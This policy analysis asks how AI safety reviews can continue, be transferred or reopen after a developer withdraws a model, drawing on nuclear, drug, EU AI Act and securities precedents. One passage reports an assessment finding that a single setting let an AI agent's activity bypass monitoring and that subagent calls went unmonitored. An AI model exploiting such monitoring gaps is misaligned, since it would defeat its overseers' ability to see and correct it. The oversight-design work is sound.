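A company that has applied to build or run a nuclear plant can't always withdraw on its own terms. Under *§ 2.107 Withdrawal of application*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can attach conditions to a withdrawal before it issues a notice of hearing. It can also respond to the request by denying the application or dismissing it with prejudice, which generally prevents the applicant from submitting it again. After the notice, the presiding officer sets the terms, usually a licensing board of legal and technical experts that hears disputes. If the applicant has already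 cleared land for the plant, for example, the board could require it to repair the site. Withdrawing doesn't let anyone remove documents from the NRC's files.

The rule appears to be unchanged by this year's reforms. NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the March proposal to speed up hearings, proposed changes to other sections of the same rules but not to this one. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes the final version and mentions no change to withdrawal. The final version applies to contested cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026.

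The Department of Energy planned to bury the country's most radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and applied for permission to build in 2008. After a change of administration, it asked in March 2010 to withdraw the application with prejudice. The licensing board refused because Congress had required the department to apply and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide, so in the board's view the department couldn't end the review by itself.

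In 2011 the NRC's commissioners split evenly on whether to overturn the board's refusal, so it stood. But they also told the board to suspend the case because there was no new money for it. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to restart the review with the roughly $11 million it had left. NRC staff finished their safety report in January 2015. They found that the proposal met most of the requirements, but recommended against authorising construction, partly because the department hadn't secured the land and water rights it needed. The hearing remained suspended.

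The Yucca Mountain case shows that officials can finish a technical review after the applicant has tried to withdraw. It is weaker support for a general rule, because the board relied on a law that Congress had written for this one project, and ordinary applicants who give up on a reactor can usually withdraw. The case also shows that a review needs funding as well as legal authority, which matters for AI because CAISI's budget is small.

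AI review also differs from nuclear review in practice, because a reviewer with a complete file might still be unable to finish without access to the model. The NRC's staff could work from an application of several thousand pages that they already had.

### A licence that outlasts the reactor

When a company closes a reactor for good, its licence continues past its expiry date. Under section 50.51 of the NRC's regulations, the licence still authorises "ownership and possession" of the facility until the NRC tells the company in writing that it has ended. The NRC's *§ 52.109 Continuation of combined license*, the matching rule for plants with a combined construction and operating licence, requires the owner to decontaminate and dismantle the plant and keep its spent fuel safe during this period.

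Used fuel is still intensely radioactive and gives off heat after the reactor stops, so somebody has to cool and guard it. If the licence expired, there might be nobody legally responsible for the most dangerous material at the site.

According to the eCFR, the right to run the reactor ends much sooner, once the NRC has formally recorded the owner's certifications that it has permanently shut the reactor down and removed the fuel. The owner has 60 years from shutdown to finish decommissioning, unless the NRC approves more time to protect public health and safety. Under another part of the eCFR, a separate licence for storing spent fuel also continues until the NRC ends it in writing.

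AI law could separate the right to operate from the duty to look after what remains in the same way. A developer that certified it had withdrawn a model would immediately lose any right to run it, but would still have to secure the weights and report any theft. Developers would then be much less tempted to fake a withdrawal, because secretly using the model would be illegal.

The reactor at Maine Yankee, a nuclear plant on the coast of Maine, last ran in December 1996. The owners decided the following year to close the plant and had finished demolishing it by 2005. But the federal government had no permanent place for the spent fuel, so the owners kept it in steel and concrete containers at the site, where the company must still guard it. Storing and guarding the fuel costs around $10 million a year.

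CustomsMobile's republished copy of *§ 53.1405* shows that the NRC has repeated the continuation rule for newer reactor designs. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports a proposal for a broad overhaul, so the NRC may revise its reactor regulations further, but used fuel would remain hazardous whatever the new rules required.

### Who pays and who declares the end

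| | What remains | Who bears the cost | Who declares the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trial | Unused doses, and patients who took the drug | Mainly the sponsor | The sponsor can withdraw; the FDA can also terminate the IND |
| EU marketing application | The company's reasons and any assessment report | The EMA publishes; the company risks its reputation | The company |
| Research on people | Participants and their data | Researchers lose time, and participants may lose treatment | The approval ends automatically; the board decides whether work can resume |
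| Nuclear application | The NRC's files, and any damage to the site | Mainly the applicant | The NRC or its licensing board |
| Closed reactor | Spent fuel and contamination | The owner, its customers and sometimes taxpayers | The NRC, in writing |

Applicants generally have less control over when their duties end if what they leave behind is more dangerous. A drug company can withdraw its application freely because it can't sell the drug without approval. A reactor owner can stop producing electricity whenever it likes, but it can't decide for itself when its duty to guard the fuel ends. A developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights is more like the reactor owner, while one that has deleted every copy is more like a drug company that has destroyed its stock.

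Reactor owners must also set money aside for decommissioning while the plant is still earning revenue. Even so, Maine Yankee's owners had to sue the federal government for failing to start collecting spent fuel in 1998 as promised, and the courts awarded them damages from public funds. Guarding a sealed AI model should be far cheaper, since the weights fit on a small stack of drives. The larger expense would be finishing the review, which needs skilled people and computing power. A developer could pay a deposit to cover this before training begins, so the money would be available if the developer later withdrew or went bankrupt.

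### Why a model is harder to close

The biggest problem with applying the drug rules to AI is that model weights can be copied. If a sponsor sends out 1,000 vials, gets 940 back and has records of 60 injections, it can account for them all. But if a developer gives a model's weights to ten partners and all ten return their drives, any of them could have made another copy, and the returned drive wouldn't show it. A duty to return the weights would therefore need to start long before withdrawal, with a log of every copy and technical limits on making new ones.

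A reactor owner can't duplicate spent fuel, and moving it takes heavy equipment and thick shielding. A thief could copy an AI model, however, and a continuing duty on the developer would not control that copy, so a model needs stricter security from the beginning.

Danger is also harder to measure in a model than at a reactor site. The NRC releases a former site for any use only if the remaining contamination would expose a typical member of the most affected group to no more than 25 millirem of radiation a year and is as low as reasonably achievable. A surveyor can take readings and estimate the dose. No comparable figure exists for AI. A model that fails to break into a test network today might succeed next month with the same weights but better tools or instructions.

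Radioactive material also decays at a known rate, so engineers can predict how dangerous it will be in 50 years. A model's danger can't be predicted this way, because it may fall as software companies fix the flaws the model can exploit, or rise as people find better ways to use the model. Ending duties after a fixed period would therefore be hard to justify while the model's weights still exist.

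The ethics rules avoid part of this problem because a board doesn't have to prove that a study is dangerous before its approval lapses. But the board still has to judge the risks before it renews approval. Boards have decades of experience with drugs and surgery, while AI reviewers have much less experience and no settled test for showing that a model has become safe. If a law halted a model until its developer passed such a test, the halt could become permanent by accident.

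An official could check what a developer has done with a model more easily than whether the model is safe. When the NRC ends a reactor licence, it checks what remains at the site and doesn't have to decide whether the old reactor would be safe to run again. The official could likewise check that the developer had deleted or sealed every copy it knew of and ended all use of the model. That would be a reason to end the duty to keep testing the model, but a developer that had sealed the weights instead of deleting them would still have to guard them.

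## How a review can be continued, transferred or reopened without the developer's cooperation

A reviewer that loses a developer's cooperation can still use what it has already collected, but it usually needs legal powers to get anything more. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer starts a 60-day review on day 0 of an unreleased model large enough to require one. By day 15, the model has broken into two of the six test networks the reviewer has tried, and the reviewer suspects it could break into real ones. On day 20, the developer cancels the launch, closes the reviewer's accounts and keeps the weights. On day 90, it starts training a successor.

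### Finishing with the evidence already collected

The easiest option is for the reviewer to write up its results so far. This requires no new access, only a right to keep its records and send them to someone who can act on them.

Unfinished tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe. Two break-ins in six attempts prove that the model can sometimes get into networks like these, but not how often. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be from 4% to 78% (a 95% confidence interval). Even if the model had failed all six times, the rate could have been as high as 46%, so the reviewer couldn't have called it safe. The reviewer should report the break-ins as a finding and leave the untested questions open.

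Investigators can learn a lot from logs without running the model. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of the AI-assisted analysis at about $400,000. The logs showed how the agents had behaved and suggested why, but they didn't show what the model would do against a different target. OpenAI agreed to extra visits so that the investigators could clear up problems with the data, and a reviewer can't count on that kind of cooperation after a developer withdraws.

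Without access to the weights or help from the developer's staff, a reviewer could test an earlier model from the same family, if the public can use it, though this would give only a rough idea of what the later model can do. The reviewer could also ask cloud companies, launch partners and former employees what they know.

The contract may prevent the reviewer from using even the evidence it already has. Charnock and colleagues describe *exit clauses*, which let a developer block publication of an evaluator's findings. In the version they outline, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. In the invented case, people would know that a review ran from day 0 to day 20, but not that the model had broken into two networks. They accept that such clauses might persuade more developers to take part, but they want guarantees that developers can't block findings. A law could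 provide such a guarantee by making exit clauses unenforceable against reports to the government.

### Demanding access under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has the clearest power now in force to demand access to a model. It can start by requesting documents from the provider under Article 91. According to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the request can cover the technical documentation the Act already requires and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. In the invented case, the Commission could ask on day 21 for the developer's own results from network intrusion tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because officials can't judge compliance without reliable information about a model's abilities and training.

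If the documents aren't enough to assess compliance, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

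The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what that access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access the provider's employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for proper testing. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

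According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the documentation rules, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a provider may be able to block such a request by refusing the access needed for the evaluation. Recall doesn't have this condition, but it achieves little if only the provider's staff use the model.

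The main penalty for refusing access is a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If turnover is below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a laboratory funded by investors might decide that the fine was worth paying.

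A developer is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting for the European Commission to run out of time. The Commission has five years to impose one, and if the developer continues to refuse to cooperate, the five years begin only when the refusal ends. Each step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage. An unlawful refusal of access might provide that evidence, and the two break-ins might help to show the risk.

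These powers may not apply in the invented case because the developer never released the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The developer could argue on day 20 that its model falls outside the definition and that the Commission therefore has no right to evaluate it. The Commission could reply that, as its guidelines suggest, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The exclusion wouldn't help a developer that had already released the model in the EU and then withdrawn it.

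The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under these articles by December 2026. Its enforcement powers began only on 2 August, and the detailed procedure took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also hold private talks with a provider before it asks for documents or access, so it may have taken steps that aren't public.

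### What the US Constitution allows

Congress has not given any agency a comparable power to demand an AI model for a safety review. If it did, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches would limit how officials could use that power.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law requiring hotels to keep records about their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement, five to four, because owners could not challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker without risking punishment. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep the records.

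The Court said that officials could still use an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records that requires no evidence of a crime, as long as the owner could contest it before complying. If officers reasonably suspected that the owner would tamper with the records, they could guard them until the hearing.

In the hypothetical case, an agency acting under a properly drafted law could demand access on day 21. If the developer objected on day 25, a judge might rule by day 35. The developer would have to preserve the model and its logs between the demand and the ruling. Daily fines, such as those in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would be easier to defend in court if they started only after the judge ruled against the developer.

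The Court allows inspections without prior review in a few closely regulated industries, but only under rules that limit inspectors' discretion. It has listed four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI developers don't fit easily in that group. The Court refused to add Los Angeles hotels, even though they needed licences and had to follow hygiene rules. Officials can also act without prior review in an emergency, but a cancelled launch would rarely be one.

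Using private reviewers probably wouldn't avoid these limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. It upheld the tests, but the case suggests courts would treat a reviewer acting under a government mandate much as they treat government inspectors.

Access under a voluntary agreement doesn't raise the same problem as long as the developer consents to it.

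If the model is large, a developer could comply with a demand by handing over files that the reviewer lacks the computing power to run. The law should therefore specify who pays for that computing power.

### Counting a refusal as a failure

A law could instead treat a refusal as a failed review. Similarly, American states can suspend the licences of drivers who refuse a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving, without proving that they were drunk. Otherwise, drunk drivers would benefit most from refusing.

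This works because the driver has a licence to lose. If the developer in the invented case needed permission to use its model internally, the law could suspend that permission on day 20, and the developer would have good reason to restore access. Without that requirement, a failed review would give it little reason to do so, because it wasn't planning to sell the model.

The rule could also be unfair, because a refusal doesn't show what a model can do, and the reviewer might have asked for something unreasonable, such as unrelated customer data. The developer should be able to contest the scope of a demand without failing, as long as it stops using the model during the dispute. The public record should also list the result as "failed for refusing access", so that nobody thinks the model failed a test.

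### When the reviewer changes

Under the European Commission's regulation, a developer can object that an expert appointed by the Commission isn't independent, but only the Commission can end the appointment. Leaving that decision to the regulator is the easiest way to stop a developer from ending a review by dismissing the reviewer. If the developer hires its own reviewer, the law needs rules for handing the review over.

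Article 36 of the AI Act covers what happens when a notified body, an organisation that assesses some high-risk systems, stops doing this work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*, the article took effect on 2 August 2025, though the high-risk assessments begin later. A body that plans to stop must tell the national authority and the providers it serves at least a year ahead. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months after it stops only if another body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The new body must complete a full assessment within those nine months before it issues new certificates.

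If a national authority suspends, restricts or withdraws a body's right to do assessments, it must make sure somebody keeps the files and other authorities can get them. This protects the record of a review even when the reviewer has done something wrong.

But Article 36 of the AI Act doesn't cover a provider that fires a competent reviewer halfway through a review. EU medical device law comes closer, because it requires a manufacturer that changes notified bodies to make an agreement on transferring documents with the new body and, where practicable, the old one. The AI Act has no equivalent article.

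American securities law is better at exposing the reason for a change of auditor. If its auditor resigns or is dismissed, a listed company must disclose this within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. It must describe any significant disagreements with the auditor over the accounts or the audit during roughly the past two years. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this description, and normally has ten business days to file the letter.

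The rule also covers some suspicions the auditor hadn't finished investigating. If the auditor had told the company that it needed to widen the audit significantly, but was dismissed before it could, the company must disclose this. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a reviewer that had warned the developer about a dangerous capability but had not yet reported it to the government.

Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, shows how the rule works. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned on 24 October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what management had told it. The company disclosed this six days later, and its shares fell by about a third that day. The disclosure gave investors an early warning but didn't prove wrongdoing, and a committee set up by the company's board later reported no evidence of misconduct.

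Suppose the developer in the invented case also dismisses its reviewer on day 20, a Monday. Under a copy of the 8-K rule, it would have to report the dismissal and the suspected capability by Friday, day 24. The old reviewer's letter would be due by day 38. A provision modeled on Article 36 could also require the old reviewer to hand over its files, and bar the developer from using the model until a new reviewer agreed in writing to take over. The new reviewer would begin by repeating the network tests.

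The public version should say that a disagreement exists without explaining how the model broke in. The developer might still look for a more lenient replacement reviewer. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A law could also let the government choose the replacement whenever a developer dismisses a reviewer that has raised a serious concern.

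A reviewer might become unavailable even if the developer doesn't dismiss it. Under the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's licence could be revoked if, for example, new technology made its methods obsolete. A handover rule should cover this too, since revoking the licence would not make the model less dangerous.

### Closing the review on conditions

Finishing every review would sometimes waste effort. If the developer in the invented case really has no use for the model, an official could stop testing if the developer agrees to conditions that keep the model out of use.

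During talks with the AI Office under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The European Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This only works if the provider offers commitments, so an official needs the power to impose conditions on a developer that refuses to cooperate.

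For the invented case, an official might impose these:

- The official gives written reasons that list the completed tests, the missing ones and the two break-ins.
- Someone outside the company keeps the reviewer's record for as long as any copy of the weights exists.
- The developer deletes or seals the weights.
- Nobody uses the model, including for internal research or to generate training data.
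- The developer gives 30 days' notice before it trains the model again, starts a successor or transfers the weights.

The ban on use and the duty to preserve the weights should begin automatically on day 20, because an official may need several weeks to set the final terms. Otherwise, the developer could use the model heavily or destroy the evidence in the meantime. If the official closed the review on day 45, the developer could no longer treat the withdrawal as passing the review, and the reviewer could move on to another model.

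A developer that disagrees should be able to appeal, or to end the conditions by letting the reviewer finish and clear the model. It could also delete the weights and ask the official to end the duties that no longer serve a purpose.

### Which conditions outsiders can check

*Embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, are the most promising way to check these conditions. They can compare documents with live systems and ask staff about differences. If their job is to examine the company continuously, it doesn't end when a launch is cancelled. But companies currently accept them voluntarily and may be able to end the arrangement.

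In the first assessment of this kind, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found that changing one software setting could make an AI agent's activity bypass monitoring. It also found a bug that prevented monitoring of calls to *subagents*, which are helpers that an agent starts. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day, according to Charnock and colleagues. An assessor checking a ban on internal use would therefore have to test the monitoring itself, because some activity may not appear in the logs.

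| Condition | What an assessor could check | How far this works today |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons and an outside record | Whether the documents exist and are complete | Well |
| Deleted weights | Known copies, backups and deletion logs | Partly; a hidden copy would escape |
| Sealed weights | Encryption, access keys and storage machines | Partly; assessors still need to pilot this |
| No internal use | Logs, permissions, live monitoring and staff accounts | Partly; METR's work shows that monitoring can have gaps |
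| No large training run | Computing records and training code | Partly; companies' record-keeping varies |
| No small training experiment | The same records, and staff reports | Poorly |
| No transfer of ownership | Contracts and company records | Well for open sales, poorly for secret copying |

Renewed training is harder to detect when the training run is smaller. A new frontier model needs a huge number of chips for weeks or months, so an assessor with full access to the company's computing records should notice it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier analysis, which found that about half of the technical advances behind two well-known models were developed with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. Further training of a withdrawn model isn't quite the same kind of work, but the finding suggests that a determined team could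 hide small experiments.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research and says that some aren't ready for use. He designed them for an international agreement to halt the most dangerous research, so many would be excessive for one cancelled model. A few could work on a small scale. For example, at least five employees from different parts of the company could sign regular statements that nobody was using or training the model. Reviewers could also test the developer's later models for unexplained jumps in ability, which might reveal undeclared training.

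Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, and only the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. The METR and Redwood assessments later that year involved much deeper access than most earlier reviews, but they were too short and narrow to show that those levels had become feasible.

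For now, a conditional closure relies partly on the developer telling the truth, so it needs heavy penalties for lying and protection for employees who report lies. A financial reward might also persuade an engineer to report a secret training run that an assessor would miss. Scher points to the securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

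### What should reopen a closed review

The European Commission's regulation lists several grounds for reopening proceedings against a provider, including broken commitments, misleading information and a significant change in the model's systemic risks. Officials can therefore still act on new facts after proceedings close. These grounds apply to proceedings that could lead to a fine, but a law on safety reviews could use similar ones. Four events should reopen a review automatically.

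Any further training of the withdrawn weights should reopen the review, even if the developer calls it a repair. The training might remove the fault, but it could also make it harder to detect. Reviewers could start with the tests that raised the original concern, so a genuine repair needn't wait for a full review.

If a model or its developer is being sold, the review should reopen before the weights move or the buyer takes control. The buyer should also accept the existing conditions in writing before then. If it learned about them only afterwards, it might already have copied the model onto its own servers.

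A successor model should trigger a review if the developer trains it from the old model's weights or outputs, or builds it on the same base model. Otherwise, a developer could change the name and start with a clean record. The reviewer can use the earlier findings to decide where to look first, though they don't prove that the successor is dangerous.

Theft, unauthorised use or an attack linked to the model should reopen the review immediately. The developer should preserve the weights and logs as evidence.

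Charnock and colleagues propose other events that could prompt a new assessment, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power for each task. These events matter less for a sealed model, but they would be important if an official allowed limited internal use. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't see such events and have to rely on the developer to report them.

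It would help to require the developer to confirm every six months that it had kept the conditions, and to reopen the review if no confirmation arrived. Brundage and colleagues make a related proposal, that audit findings should list the assumptions behind them and automatically expire when an important one no longer holds. In the invented case, the closure would be based on the assumption that nobody was using the weights. If an assessor found that someone was, the closure would end without an official having to prove again that the model was dangerous.

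### The invented case under different rules

The table compares simplified versions of the rules, assuming the developer obeys them and doesn't plan to release the successor yet. In the last row, a law also lets an official impose the conditions above.

| Rules | After the developer withdraws on day 20 | When it trains a successor on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Release-based | The duty to finish the review ends, and staff can keep using the model | No review until the developer plans a release |
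| Severity-based | The review continues, if necessary after a court rules on access around day 35 | The successor needs its own review once it meets the legal test |
| Voluntary | The developer can lawfully end access | The developer doesn't have to tell anyone |
| With conditional closure | Use stops at once, and an official sets the final terms on day 45 | The developer has given notice by day 60, so the review has already reopened |

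Under release-based rules, the break-ins may be forgotten. If the developer decides to release the successor on day 300, a new reviewer may start without knowing about them. If the developer only ever uses the successor internally, the new review may never happen.

Severity-based rules keep the original review open, but they may not stop the developer from using the model during a dispute, and they could leave the reviewer with a growing backlog of cases. A smaller successor model could fall below a computation threshold for review, but a trigger based on the model's origins would still apply.

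Under voluntary rules, a developer that withdrew could still let the reviewer finish, and the agreement might let the government keep the findings from the first 20 days. But nobody could make the developer return before day 90.

Under conditional closure, the developer would have to announce the successor by day 60. The reviewer could spend the next 30 days rereading the old record, preparing new network tests and deciding when to run them during training. Training could still begin on day 90 unless the law also required the reviewer or an official to agree first.

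Lawmakers could add conditional closure to release-based or severity-based rules. A voluntary agreement could include the same terms, but a developer could refuse to sign it. If the developer signed and then broke the terms, the government might have only a contract claim.

Under conditional closure, a dishonest developer could still begin training in secret on day 90, and an assessor might not discover it for months. But the training would break a specific rule, so an employee who knew about it would have a clear violation to report, and officials could reopen the review without first proving that the successor was dangerous.
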